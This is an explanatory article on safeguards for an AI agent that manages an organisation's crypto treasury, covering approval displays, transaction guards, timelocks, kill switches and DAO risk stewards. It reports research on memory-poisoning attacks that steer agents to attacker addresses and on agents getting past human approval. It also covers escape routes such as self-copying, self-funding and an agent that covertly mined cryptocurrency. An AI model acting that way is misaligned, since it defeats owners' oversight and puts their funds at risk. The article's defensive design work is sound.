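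If a simulation fails, the approval request should show the failure prominently. The treasury's routine transactions are transfers, swaps and loan repayments, which normally simulate successfully, so its policy engine can refuse any transaction that fails simulation.

### A request for one invoice payment

Suppose a new supplier sends a bill for 5,000 USDT. The treasury's main account holds 47,000 USDC, after the organisation moved $3,000 to the separate invoice wallet. The agent prepares a batch that gives an exchange contract a token allowance, swaps USDC for exactly 5,000 USDT, pays the supplier and cancels any remaining allowance. A good request to the director would contain the following.

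| Item | What the director sees |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The full address, marked "new: no previous payments" |
| Amount | The supplier receives exactly 5,000 USDT |
| Worst acceptable price | The account spends at most 5,025 USDC; the current quote is 5,004 |
| Balances | USDC falls from 47,000 to no less than 41,975; the loan and its collateral do not change |
| Token allowances | Up to 5,025 USDC for the exchange contract during the transaction, none afterwards |
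| Account rules | No change to owners, threshold, modules or code |
| Simulation | Succeeded, with the time and block number |
| Expiry | 24 hours after the agent made the request |
| Agent's reasons (unverified) | "Invoice 118 for website maintenance, due on Friday" |

The recipient's history is probably the most useful item, because it shows at once that the address is new. For a regular supplier, the same line might read "paid 11 times, usually $600". The software should match the whole address when looking up this history, because scammers create addresses whose first and last characters match those of a familiar one.

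A genuine new supplier has no history either, so the director should phone to confirm the address, using the number in the signed contract.

By approving the worst acceptable price, the director accepts that the payment may cost up to $21 more than the quote. A narrower limit would save a little money at most but make the swap more likely to fail before she answers.

The expiry has to be part of the transaction, because signatures on a Safe transaction do not expire by themselves. Many exchange contracts accept a deadline with each swap. If someone submits the signed batch after the deadline, the swap fails and the supplier's payment fails with it.

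The agent's reasons are still worth showing, because the invoice number helps the director find the document, which she should open in the organisation's own records. But any fact she needs for her decision should also appear outside the agent's text.

The director can rely on the request only if it meets three requirements:

- Trusted software builds the display from the transaction, not from the agent's account of it.
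- The transaction that executes is exactly the one she approved, within the stated price bounds.
- The agent cannot reach the channel through which she approves it.

### Building the display from the transaction

To meet the first requirement, software that the agent cannot change should decode the data awaiting signature and fill in every line except the agent's reasons. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that displays built from the action itself led to far better decisions than the agent's own descriptions, although the tests used simulated approvers and language models rather than people.

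Passkeys, which many phones and laptops use in place of passwords, can sign an approval after a fingerprint check, but they do not display what they are signing, so the reviewer still relies on the web page or app. A hardware wallet that supports clear signing shows the transaction details on its own screen.

A Princeton study, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, shows what can go wrong when the agent itself asks for confirmation. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave blockchain tasks to agents whose stored memory contained false instructions. They also told some of the agents to show the details of every transaction and wait for the user's explicit confirmation. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models tested. The last two columns show how many tasks it completed when its memory contained no false instructions.

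| Type of task | Attack success, standard instructions | Attack success, told to confirm | Normal tasks completed, standard instructions | Normal tasks completed, told to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers and other basic actions | 80% | 18% | 21 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Trading | 74% | 36% | 74 of 78 | 61 of 78 |
| DAO votes and digital collectibles | 78% | 60% | 31 of 32 | 28 of 32 |

d'Oleire Uquillas writes in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, a summary for the university, that forcing confirmation "didn't help much", because the agent asked for permission but kept the attacker's address as the default. That fits the last row, where the false memories were the most manipulative. With GPT-4o-mini, the order to confirm slightly raised the success rate of attacks in that category, from 85% to 89%. It helped much more against the cruder attacks on basic actions, but it stopped the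 agent from finishing about half of its normal tasks.

The models are old, and current ones may resist such manipulation better. The study also did not test human reviewers. Confirmation was only an instruction to the model, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. The results therefore give reason to distrust questions that an agent writes from its own memory, but they do not show that an independent checkpoint would fail.

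However, an independent display would not fully solve the problem of false data. If the agent's memory held the wrong address for a regular supplier, the display would accurately show that wrong address, and the director would notice the error only if she could compare it with the correct one. The treasury should therefore keep suppliers' addresses in a list that only people can edit, and the software should take the names and payment histories in each request from that list.

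### Executing only what the reviewer approved

If the director signs with her own key, the instructions can't change after she signs. If she presses a button and a service signs for her later, the transaction could change in between. The service should record a hash of the transaction she saw, sign only a transaction with the same hash, and accept each approval only once. Alqithami similarly recommends a signer that refuses any request without a validated record of the intended action. A new recipient, a larger amount or a higher maximum price needs a new request.

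Identical instructions can still have different results if the state of the blockchain changes. Ghosh's answer is to turn the simulated result into conditions that the account enforces. The account records its balances, carries out the instructions and then checks that:

- no balance has fallen by more than the simulation predicted
- each predicted gain has arrived, less a tolerance of 1%
- approved payees have received their money
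- allowances and the ownership of contracts are as predicted

A single failure cancels the whole transaction, as with the conditions on a MetaMask delegation. The action and the check belong to the same transaction, so nobody can change the state between them.

With these conditions in place, the attacker gained nothing in any of the 50 drift scenarios. The account cancelled 40 of the transactions, and in the other 10 the attacker found no profitable move that the conditions allowed. The system also let through 117 of 120 harmless scenarios. The checks added about 41,000 units of gas, the measure of computation that Ethereum's fees are based on. That is roughly twice what a simple transfer of ether uses, but the added fee is small compared with the $5,000 payment it protects.

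Before signing, Ghosh's guard also limits the loss that the payment itself does not explain:

unexplained loss = value that leaves the account − value that enters it − payments that reach approved payees

At the worst acceptable price, the invoice payment has an unexplained loss of 5,025 − 5,000, or $25. The formula uses the amount the supplier receives because some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer. Ghosh's first draft used the amount sent, and an independent audit found that this could hide a loss. The director's request should likewise show the amount the supplier will receive.

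These conditions do not cover permits signed outside a transaction or assets that the account does not track. They also allow small losses that stay within each transaction's limits. All nine harmful scenarios that Ghosh's system failed to prevent involved a series of such losses, and only a cap on the running total contained them.

The swap's maximum of 5,025 USDC already covers the treasury's main risk in this payment. A final instruction in the batch could check that the supplier received 5,000 USDT and that no allowance remains. If the price moves too far, the payment fails, the organisation loses a transaction fee and the agent has to ask for approval again.

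### Keeping the approval channel out of the agent's reach

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, reports that agents could sometimes get past a commercial wallet's human approval step. It also proves that secure approval needs a trusted device or an equivalent outside the agent's control. The treasury's agent may deliver a request, but only the director's device should be able to answer it. The organisation also has to protect the procedures for replacing a lost device or adding a new one, since whoever controls them can control later approvals.

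If the director reads requests on a computer that the agent can use, the agent may be able to alter the page. Her hardware wallet is the only display she can trust in that case, and its small screen has to show at least the recipient, the amount and the most the account can spend. She should send a small payment first to find out what it shows for a batch. If it shows only a hash, the agent can propose the swap and the supplier's payment as separate transactions, which the device may be able to decode. If it still can't, she should not sign until she has checked the hash and the decoded contents on a second computer that the agent has never used.

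## Letting the agent act while keeping the power to stop it

Checking a request that carefully takes the director several minutes, which is too long for a supplier's usual $80 bill. For routine payments, it makes more sense to let the agent act and have a person step in only when something looks wrong. The person might have time to cancel a payment before it goes through, hear about it afterwards, or investigate after an automatic limit has suspended the agent.

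### Notice after a payment

How much money a notice sent after a payment can save depends on how much the agent can spend before somebody reads it. The invoice wallet has a rolling cap of $1,000 a day, so the organisation loses at most $1,000 if the director stops the agent within 24 hours of the first bad payment.

The notice should come from software that reads the blockchain, not from the agent. Receiving no notice doesn't prove that all is well. Cuesta Cañada (2026) writes in *Timelock Guard*, which describes a security tool for the Optimism blockchain, that monitoring often misses blockchain events and that attackers can fool it into missing them. If the monitoring service sends a summary every day, even when there were no payments, the director will notice when the service has failed.

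### How a timelock works

A timelock delays a payment so that the reviewer has a chance to stop it. Protocols have long used timelocks to give users time to withdraw their money before a rule change takes effect. Gnosis Guild offers one called the Delay Modifier, which sits between a Safe account and the modules that act through it.

Suppose the invoice wallet is a Safe, and a regular supplier bills $900 instead of the usual $600. According to the contract's code on Gnosisscan, a website for inspecting the Gnosis blockchain, the payment goes through four steps:

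1. The agent submits the payment to the Delay Modifier, which gives it the next number in a queue and records the time and a hash of its contents. Only modules that the contract's owner has enabled can add to the queue.
2. The contract publishes the destination, the amount and the full instructions. A monitoring service can decode these and alert the reviewers.
3. The payment waits for a set period, say 24 hours. During this time, the contract's owner can cancel it by moving the queue's counter past its number.
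4. After the wait, anyone can trigger the payment by submitting the same details. The contract checks them against the hash and passes the payment to the Safe. If the owner has set an expiry period, someone has to trigger the payment before it ends.

A queued payment can therefore go through without the agent. If the director only switches off the agent's server, the recipient can still trigger the payment the next day.

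The contract executes transactions strictly in order, so the owner cancels a bad payment by moving the counter past it. This also cancels every payment still waiting ahead of it, and the agent has to resubmit the good ones. The counter cannot move beyond the end of the queue, so an agent that still has access can add the bad payment again. The owner should disable the agent's access first and then clear the queue, preferably in one batch.

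A payment that fails, perhaps because the wallet is short of money, blocks everything queued behind it until it expires or the owner skips it, so the treasury should set an expiry period. If reviewers need more time to investigate, the owner can lengthen the wait, and the new period also applies to payments already in the queue. A shorter wait would apply to those payments too, so the agent must never control that setting.

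The Delay Modifier does not normally delay transactions that a Safe's owners sign. A contributor to Safe's forum found it better suited to modules and wrote a separate timelock for owners, described in *An easy to use timelock for the Safe Wallet*. Optimism's Timelock Guard also delays owners' transactions. The owners collect their signatures and schedule the transaction publicly, and the Safe cannot execute it until the delay has passed.

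Cuesta Cañada thinks a timelock would probably have prevented the Bybit theft. This is plausible because a public queue would have let others inspect the real transaction, but someone would still have had to look at it and recognise the danger.

### How long the delay should be

A simple model of response times assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to respond in any minute, whatever the time of day. Response times then follow an exponential distribution, and

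chance of responding in time = 1 − e^(−delay ÷ mean response time)

A reviewer whose response time averages four hours responds within 15 minutes about 6% of the time and within 24 hours over 99% of the time. The 15-minute delay in Wallet Guy's example configuration would therefore rarely help such a reviewer. On one Delay Modifier listed by Gnosisscan, five transactions between October 2025 and January 2026 each went through about three minutes after entering the queue. The same reviewer would respond that quickly about 1% of the time, so such a short delay is useful mainly to software that can cancel automatically.

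The number of people who must agree to cancel also matters. The table assumes two reviewers who respond independently, each taking four hours on average.

| Delay | One reviewer | Either of two can cancel | Both must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 1 hour | 22% | 39% | 5% |
| 4 hours | 63% | 86% | 40% |
| 12 hours | 95% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 24 hours | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

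If a Safe with a threshold of two owns the Delay Modifier, the last column applies. Making one person the owner would speed up cancellation, but that person could also shorten the delay or give another program access to the queue.

To stop a bad payment, a reviewer must recognise it as well as respond in time. A reviewer who recognises 70% of bad payments would stop about 4% of all bad payments with a 15-minute delay, 67% with 12 hours and 70% with 24 hours. Beyond 12 hours, a clearer notice would help more than a longer delay. Good payments can go through without a reply once the delay ends, but someone still has to look at each notice.

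The model's weakest assumption is that people respond equally quickly at all hours. An attacker can queue a payment at 6 p.m. on a Friday, 63 hours before the office opens on Monday. A reviewer whose response time averages four hours over the year may not see it until then. For large transfers, the treasury needs either a delay of about 72 hours or a signer on duty at weekends.

### Transactions that should not wait

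A delay suits payments out of the treasury, since suppliers rarely mind waiting an extra day. It is less suitable for swaps because the price may move during the wait and everyone can see the pending swap.

The Delay Modifier also lets a trader choose when the swap happens. Suppose the treasury has queued a sale of 10 ether to the pool described earlier, with a minimum of 19,600 stablecoins. Once the wait is over, the trader sells about 5.2 ether to the pool, triggers the treasury's sale at the lower price and buys the ether back, all in one transaction. The treasury receives 19,600 stablecoins instead of 19,802, and the trader keeps the $202 difference, before fees. A swap that is queued for a day needs a looser minimum so that it can still execute if the price falls. If the treasury set the minimum 5% below the quote, the trader could take about $990.

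A person can instead approve a swap shortly before it executes, or the agent can make small swaps within a cap without waiting. Loan repayments should not wait in the queue either, since the loan could be liquidated in the meantime. Borrowing more and withdrawing collateral are rarely urgent, and the treasury already requires approval for both.

### Suspending the agent automatically

Some losses happen faster than any reviewer can respond. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin considers real-time monitoring valuable but often too slow, and would add mandatory confirmations or delays for critical actions. Allen and colleagues describe a circuit breaker that suspends an agent's permissions when the agent spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. They compare it to the trading halts that stock markets use during extreme price swings.

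A good trigger is rarely set off by normal work. The treasury pays about three invoices a week, or 0.6 per working day. If bills arrive independently, five or more will fall on the same day about once in ten years. A breaker that refuses the fifth payment of the day and suspends the agent would cause few false alarms, although there would be more if bills bunched at the end of the month. If an attacker made the agent send a stranger $100 at a time, the breaker would limit the loss to $400.

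A limit on losses is harder to set. The breaker should count only losses that price changes and approved payments don't explain. If it measured the treasury's total value instead, a sharp fall in ether would suspend the agent just when the loan needed a repayment.

Activity limits should also cover what the agent spends outside its wallet. Mavrou reports in *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* that agents stuck in a loop ran up $47,000 in API costs, the charges for automated requests to outside services. A wallet limit would not cap such a bill if the organisation paid it by credit card.

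A language model can watch for subtler signs of trouble, but it is too unreliable to be the only trigger for stopping an agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. The results show that the same monitor can catch an attack in one trial and miss it in another, but they don't predict how often a monitor would miss a fraudulent invoice, because Anthropic designed the attacks for the test.

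Axios also reports that when OpenAI gets a serious alert about its own agents, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unlike a timelock, this rule stops the activity when responders are unsure. The treasury could have software suspend invoice payments if nobody clears an alert within 30 minutes. With a reviewer who takes four hours on average, about seven in eight alerts would suspend the agent, so the rule is practical only if false alarms are rare.

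### Who may stop the agent and who may restart it

Pausing invoice payments by mistake makes a few suppliers wait, while restarting a compromised agent could lose the organisation everything the agent can reach. The agent should therefore be easy to stop and hard to restart. The agent, the monitoring software, the director and the treasurer should each be able to pause payments alone. Only a person should be able to resume them, and raising a limit or restoring the agent's access to the main account should require both the director and the treasurer. WAIaaS follows part of this pattern. According to Wallet Guy, recovery from its kill switch requires a signature from the owner's key, which the agent does not hold.

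If one signature were always enough to cancel a transaction, a thief with one stolen key could block every payment indefinitely. Optimism's Timelock Guard reduces this risk by raising the number of signatures needed after each consecutive cancellation. The first cancellation takes one signature, the next takes two, and a successful transaction returns the number to one. The requirement never exceeds either the number of owners who must sign a transaction or the number who could block every transaction by refusing to sign. In an account where two of three owners must sign, both numbers are two.

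The rising cancellation requirement creates a weakness if the agent is one of the three owners. An attacker who controls the agent could cancel a harmless transaction, so that the next cancellation needs two signatures. If the attacker has also tricked the treasurer into signing a transaction that steals funds, the director could no longer cancel it alone. The organisation can avoid this by making the agent a proposer instead of an owner.

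Pausing invoice payments should not stop loan repayments, or an attacker could use the pause to cause a liquidation. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. Two switches could be enough for the treasury, one for invoices and one for repayments.

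### The order of an emergency stop

Suppose the director discovers that the agent has paid a stranger. She doesn't know whether it misread an invoice or somebody else controls it, so she should assume the worse case and work in this order:

1. Suspend signing. She tells the signing service to refuse the agent's requests, and the account's owners disable the agent's access to the Delay Modifier and any other modules. Until they do, the agent can replace whatever they cancel. Shutting down the agent's server helps, but is not enough if someone has copied its key.
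2. Cancel transactions that have not yet executed, starting with those that could go through soonest. They may be in a timelock, in the Safe's queue of partly signed transactions or in the network's waiting pool.
3. Revoke session keys, delegations and token allowances. If a thief is already using an allowance, cancelling it comes first.
4. Deal with open positions, such as the loan.

The director can do the first part of step 1 alone if the signing service allows it. The changes to the Safe need two signatures, so she should call the treasurer immediately. Revoking permissions on a blockchain also takes a transaction, so the organisation should keep some ether available for the fee. It should also prepare the instructions in advance.

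Cuesta Cañada warns that clearing a Safe's Timelock Guard settings allows previously scheduled transactions, including cancelled ones, to be scheduled again. Their old signatures may still be valid, so the owners should also move the Safe's serial number past those transactions.

Nobody can revoke an unrestricted private key. If a thief steals one from the agent's computer, the owner has to move the money to a new account before the thief takes it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an experimental agent with the same weakness. Anyone who steals its key gains full authority over it, and the owner cannot transfer that authority to a new key.

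Once the agent has stopped, the loan may go unwatched. If a separate bot makes the repayments, the director should check that it is still running and that the attacker could not have reached its key. Otherwise, she and the treasurer should repay enough to leave a comfortable margin. At a health factor of 1.2, repaying $30,000 would raise it to 2, and the price of ether could then halve before anyone could liquidate the loan.

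### When someone else stops the model

An agent can also stop without its owner's consent if the model it runs on becomes unavailable. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models abruptly for all its customers to comply. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that they returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

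Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an agent could have switched to one of them. BeInCrypto warns that after such a switch, the new model may assess risks differently or miss things the old one would have caught, even if the product looks unchanged. The treasury could suspend invoice payments whenever the model changes, until a person approves the replacement.

Loan protection cannot wait for that approval, so there is another reason to give the job to a bot that does not use a language model. BeInCrypto also advises owners to check whether an agent has a manual mode. At the treasury, the director and the treasurer should be able to pay a bill or repay the loan without using any of the agent's software.

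### Harms that outlast the agent

Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the harm it has started. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, give the example of an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. The contract is hard to remove from the blockchain, so it may go on attracting victims after the agent has stopped.

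Marino and Juels identify three new routes to harm. The first is "autonomy", meaning that no bank or government can halt or reverse the agent's transactions. The second is "anonymity", meaning that investigators may be unable to trace a harmful contract to the agent that wrote it, and so can't shut that agent down. The third is "automaticity", meaning that a contract that guarantees payment, such as a bounty for a crime, can attract collaborators who would never trust the agent itself, and could still pay them after the agent is gone.

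In July 2025, Marino and Juels wrote that it might be impossible to stop agents from using blockchains for harmful ends, but their later revision calls this very difficult. The revision also acknowledges that exchanges can identify their customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, some contracts contain an "escape hatch", and Ethereum has rolled back transactions at least once. These controls weaken the argument but don't defeat it, since an agent may be able to avoid the exchanges and tokens that have them.

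People often reply that operators can still shut down the model and the server. Anthropic's suspension of two models shows that a provider can do this at short notice. Even an agent built to resist interference may depend on its operator. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes an agent whose developers permanently gave up their power to change its programs on the blockchain. The agent still needs signed data about its environment and a computer to produce cryptographic proofs. The operator controls both and can stop the agent by withholding either. The agent also halts if its wallet runs out of money, although a stranger could refill the wallet.

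The reply is weaker for an agent that can cover its own costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that some companies already sell access to models and servers for cryptocurrency, and that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level. A developer who controls a fund shared by the agents can still restrain them by withdrawing the money, but an agent may look for money elsewhere. Marino and Juels cite researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

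Some developers deliberately give up control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate their keys inside protected hardware. Even the people who launched these agents cannot extract the keys or sign in their place. Its example is Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successors.

An agent might also escape by copying itself to other servers. Allen and colleagues cite research in which models copied themselves on the same machine. In other tests, models could not complete the whole process on outside infrastructure, partly because of identity checks. Models are improving quickly, so an owner should not rely on these limits.

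For an ordinary owner, the reply is right about the agent but does not cover the contracts it has published. The director can shut down the server tonight, but a contract the agent published last month would keep running. Marino and Juels call for research into kill switches for such contracts. An owner whose agent has to publish contracts could require each one to include a pause function that only people control, and have a person check it before publication. The treasury's agent does not need to publish contracts, so its permissions should not allow it to. The list of approved suppliers should also keep it from renting a server or funding a second wallet.

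## Applying checkpoints to protocols and DAOs

The lending protocol's DAO can change the 80% liquidation threshold on the treasury's loan, and neither the director nor the treasurer controls that decision. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that governs funds or a protocol through blockchain votes, usually weighted by the number of tokens each member holds. If the DAO lowered the threshold to 75%, the treasury's health factor would drop from 1.6 to 1.5 without any transaction by its agent, and every other loan backed by ether would also move closer to liquidation.

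Software that changes such a number acts for everyone who uses the protocol, so no single owner can approve what it does. Token holders can approve a change together, but Aave's standard process takes 13 days and includes two votes and a one-day timelock. Even an emergency stop can need a vote if a DAO gives the power to pause to the wrong body. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* describes an incident in which Aave had to hold a full vote to pause one staking token, and proposes giving that power to a standing emergency group.

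For routine work, DAOs can instead vote on limits and let a smaller group, or software, act within them.

### Aave's Risk Stewards

A Risk Steward is a contract that can change certain parameters without a vote. The Aave DAO adopted the idea to avoid tiring its voters, since votes on small, uncontroversial risk changes had been unanimous. LlamaRisk, a non-profit that advises DeFi protocols, now recommends the changes, and the development company Aave Labs reviews them. Both must sign the changes, according to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management*. In August 2026, LlamaRisk published 13 proposals for the steward to carry out (*Monthly Community Update*, 2026).

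Aave's main limits are as follows.

| Parameter | What it controls | Largest single change | Wait between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation threshold | How much of the collateral's value counts towards the health factor | 0.5 percentage points | 72 hours |
| Supply and borrow caps | How much of a token users can deposit or borrow | 100% of the current cap | 72 hours |
| Slope 2 | How steeply interest rises when borrowers have taken most of a pool | 20 percentage points | 72 hours |
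| Price cap for staking tokens | The highest exchange rate Aave accepts for them | 5% of the current value | 72 hours |

LlamaRisk wants to cut the wait for caps and interest rates from three days to 36 hours. It keeps caps close to actual use to limit losses, so legitimate demand can suddenly rise to a cap that nobody is allowed to raise for three days. Aave lists the shorter wait as pending, although Aave Labs' *AL Development Update* (2026) reports a configuration change to the steward in August that may have been this one.

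The steward cannot set a cap or a liquidation threshold to zero. A separate Freezing Steward can block new deposits and loans in a token immediately, but only a vote can lift the freeze. In an emergency, any four of seven guardians can pause a market. The DAO can revoke a steward at any time, but the on-chain part of a vote takes five days, long enough for the steward to change the same parameter twice.

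Aave has also let software make some of these changes without signers' approval. It calls the programs Risk Agents, but Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Activation* describes the cap automation as algorithmic and simulation-based, which makes it a bot rather than an AI agent. The contracts would apply the same limits to a language model.

### How small steps add up over a month

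Suppose the signers lowered the liquidation threshold for ether by the permitted maximum every 72 hours for 30 days. These ten cuts would take the threshold from 80% to 75%. The treasury could then be liquidated after a 33% fall in the price of ether, instead of 37.5%. Its agent would start repaying after a 20% fall instead of 25%. A borrower who began the month with a health factor of 1.06 would end it below 1, even if prices had not changed.

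Caps can change much faster because each step builds on the last:

largest cap = starting cap × (1 + largest step) ^ number of steps

The table starts with a $1 million cap and includes two other sets of limits. *AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents* gives the limits for Aave's automated cap changes, and *Risk Stewards*, a proposal for the lending protocol Venus, specifies the changes Venus would treat as safe.

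| Limit on each change | Steps in 30 days | Largest possible cap |
|---|---|---|
| Aave, automated: 30% every 3 days | 10 | $13.8 million |
| Aave, manual: 100% every 72 hours | 10 | $1.02 billion |
| Venus, proposed: 50% every 24 hours | 30 | $192 billion |
| Aave, manual: 100% every 36 hours | 20 | $1.05 trillion |

Nobody expects the signers to do this, and users would notice long before the end of the month. But after a few steps these limits barely restrict the total, so the main protection is that two organisations have to sign and others can see what they have done. Venus allows smaller steps than Aave, but they can add up to a far larger total because they can happen three times as often as under Aave's 72-hour rule.

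A DAO can close the gap with an absolute limit, such as a rule that a steward may not raise a cap above four times the level voters last approved. Aave already has an absolute limit for its stablecoin, GHO, whose stewards can raise the borrowing rate in steps but never above 25% a year.

### A permitted update that caused liquidations

On 10 March 2026, an automated update that stayed within Aave's limits triggered about $26 million of liquidations. The update concerned wstETH, a token that represents staked ether and slowly gains value as staking rewards build up. Aave caps the exchange rate it accepts for wstETH to stop anyone from inflating the price and borrowing against it. The contract calculates the cap from a stored rate, a stored date and the growth allowed since that date.

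Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, by the risk company that ran the software, explains what went wrong:

1. The stored rate was 1.1572. The software tried to replace it with 1.2282, the rate from seven days earlier, and to set the date to match.
2. The contract allowed the rate to rise by only 3% every three days, so it went up to 1.1919.
3. The date had no such limit and moved all the way.
4. The contract added a few days' growth to a rate that was far too low, and arrived at a ceiling of about 1.1939. The true rate was about 1.228.

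Aave therefore undervalued wstETH by about 2.85%, which led to the liquidation of 34 accounts with very thin safety margins. Liquidators gained about 499 ether, and the protocol incurred no bad debt. Chaos Labs proposed to compensate the borrowers with 141 ether that Aave had recovered and up to 345 more from the DAO's treasury.

The rate limit worked as written, but it helped cause the loss by letting through only half of a linked change. If the contract had rejected the whole update, the old ceiling would have stayed in place and done no harm. Contracts that limit related values should therefore accept or reject changes to those values together.

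According to Rekt News' *Aave*, the update ran one block after the software submitted it, without manual review. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* adds that this was the new agent's first update, and that a simulation, or a simple comparison of the new ceiling with the current exchange rate, would have revealed the error. LlamaRisk had an interest in the outcome because it was asking for the right to co-sign updates at the time, but the arithmetic supports its claim. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update, blamed a stored rate that had not changed for over a year, and promised to add a comparison with the current exchange rate.

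A person shown "Stored rate up 3%" might have missed the error too, but almost anyone would have worried on reading "Aave's price for wstETH falls 2.85%". LlamaRisk's best suggestion is to ask, before giving software any authority, what would happen if it submitted the most extreme values its limits allow.

Limits also do not ensure that a permitted change is a good idea. In February 2026, borrowers had borrowed 95% of the ether in one Aave pool when the software that set slope 2 cut it from 8% to 6.5%. This made borrowing cheaper just when higher rates would have encouraged people to repay. LlamaRisk's *Retro* argues that 8% was the published minimum. Chaos Labs replied that this was only a starting value and that it had made the cut deliberately, because sharply higher rates could have set off a wave of forced sales. The change was well within the limit of four percentage points every eight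 hours. Voters could not settle the argument because the software's internal settings were not public. A DAO that delegates such decisions should require the operator to publish those settings.

### Who controls the ENS endowment

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) gives readable names to blockchain addresses. The company karpatkey (KPK) invests its endowment, which held about $65 million in July 2026. The Roles Modifier contract lets KPK swap and deposit the endowment's tokens, but KPK can transfer only USDC, and only to the ENS DAO's timelock. The contracts would restrict an AI agent in the same way.

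Aave's treasury uses similar rules. A committee can swap the treasury's tokens only for tokens the DAO has listed, within a budget and after a price check, and the proceeds must return to the treasury.

KPK needs new permissions to use a new protocol. Until August 2026, the DAO had to execute every change, as karpatkey's *[EP4.1] [Executable] Approve further actions and strategies for the Endowment* explains. KPK drafted the change and published the exact instructions. According to ENS DAO's *[EP 5.12] [Executable] Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions*, voters could compare the old and new permissions side by side in an app, and KPK tested the new ones on a test account. In *[EP 6.38] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey*, a security review also came with tests that any voter could run on their own computer. Token holders voted after these checks.

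These tools show what the manager will be able to do, but not whether it should. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.41] [Executable] Endowment permissions to KPK* would let KPK deposit money in two lending vaults that carry its own name. A simulation can confirm that the deposits work, but voters would have to ask KPK what it earns from them.

### What voters found in the code

In August 2026, token holders approved a much larger change that gave the ENS Foundation administrative control of the endowment. About 70% of the votes were in favour, according to The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026). Under the proposal, the Foundation's transactions would go through a timelock by default, and an elected Security Council could cancel them.

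A security review in the forum thread *[Draft] [Executable] Next Era of ENS DAO* confirmed this and described what else the code would do. Only the Foundation's account, which needs three of five signatures, can start a transaction, and anyone can execute it after nine days. The DAO has no role in the new timelock. The review also noted that the proposal's text omitted the three new addresses, so voters could check them only by reading the code or the review.

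ENS co-founder Alex Van de Sande leaned towards supporting the proposal until he checked the contracts. He voted against it because it would remove the DAO from the endowment's chain of control, according to The Defiant's *ENS Tokenholders Hand Endowment Control to a Staffed Foundation*. Token holders can still appoint and remove the Foundation's directors, but this legal right gives them no direct way to move the money.

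The endowment's account owns the Roles Modifier, so the Foundation can presumably now change KPK's permissions itself, subject to the nine-day wait and the council's veto. Neither applies to KPK's everyday trades, because the Roles Modifier bypasses the timelock. If ENS replaced KPK with an AI agent, the agent's trades would also go through immediately, and its permissions would be the main protection.

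### Agents that vote

An AI assistant could have helped ENS voters by decoding the transaction and reporting that the DAO would lose its role. A summary of only the forum post might have missed this. Assistants can also recommend a vote, prepare one for the user to sign, or vote on the user's behalf.

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin proposed the last of these. Each person would train an AI model on their own messages and stated values to vote for them on a DAO's many proposals, according to MEXC's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin proposes AI ‘stewards’ to help reinvent DAO governance* (2026). He wants to raise participation and make voters less dependent on large token holders. The models would pass only critical issues to a person, and cryptography would keep votes and sensitive data private, as Rodrigues (2026) reported for CoinDesk.

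BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* objects that the AI would interpret people's values instead of letting people express them. It proposes that people cast every vote and that AI can only read. This proposal is also only a design, and it is partly inspired by a contested claim that random number generators react to world events. The objection is still fair, because past messages cannot show what somebody would think after reading new evidence. Van de Sande's earlier views, for example, would have pointed to a yes vote.

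Correlated votes are a bigger danger. Suppose 101 voters each have a 30% chance of supporting a harmful proposal. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority supports it is less than 1 in 10,000. If they all use one model and it makes the same mistake for everyone, the chance is 30%. Personalised training should put the true figure somewhere in between, but the studies described earlier found that models share many of their errors.

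A shared model is also easier to manipulate. Every voting agent reads the text of a proposal, and its author can privately test different versions on a popular model until it votes yes. In the Princeton experiments, attackers used false memories to manipulate tasks that included DAO votes. Newer models may resist manipulation better, but an attacker who finds one weakness could use it on thousands of voters at once.

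Voting agents could also weaken the discussion before a vote. An earlier version of the ENS proposal would have handed over the DAO's operational wallet, worth about $16 million. After objections, katherine.eth, in *[Draft] [Executable] Next Era of ENS DAO*, left the wallet with the DAO and added the timelock. Some critics called these changes inadequate, but agents that only voted on the first version would not have obtained them.

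Buterin's plan depends heavily on the model recognising which issues are critical. Fixed rules would be safer for the most dangerous issues. A policy engine could require the user's decision on every proposal that changes an account's owner, a timelock or somebody's permissions, however the model classifies it. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should not vote, even to abstain. ENS, for example, counts abstentions towards the quorum, the minimum number of votes a proposal needs, so abstaining can help a proposal pass.

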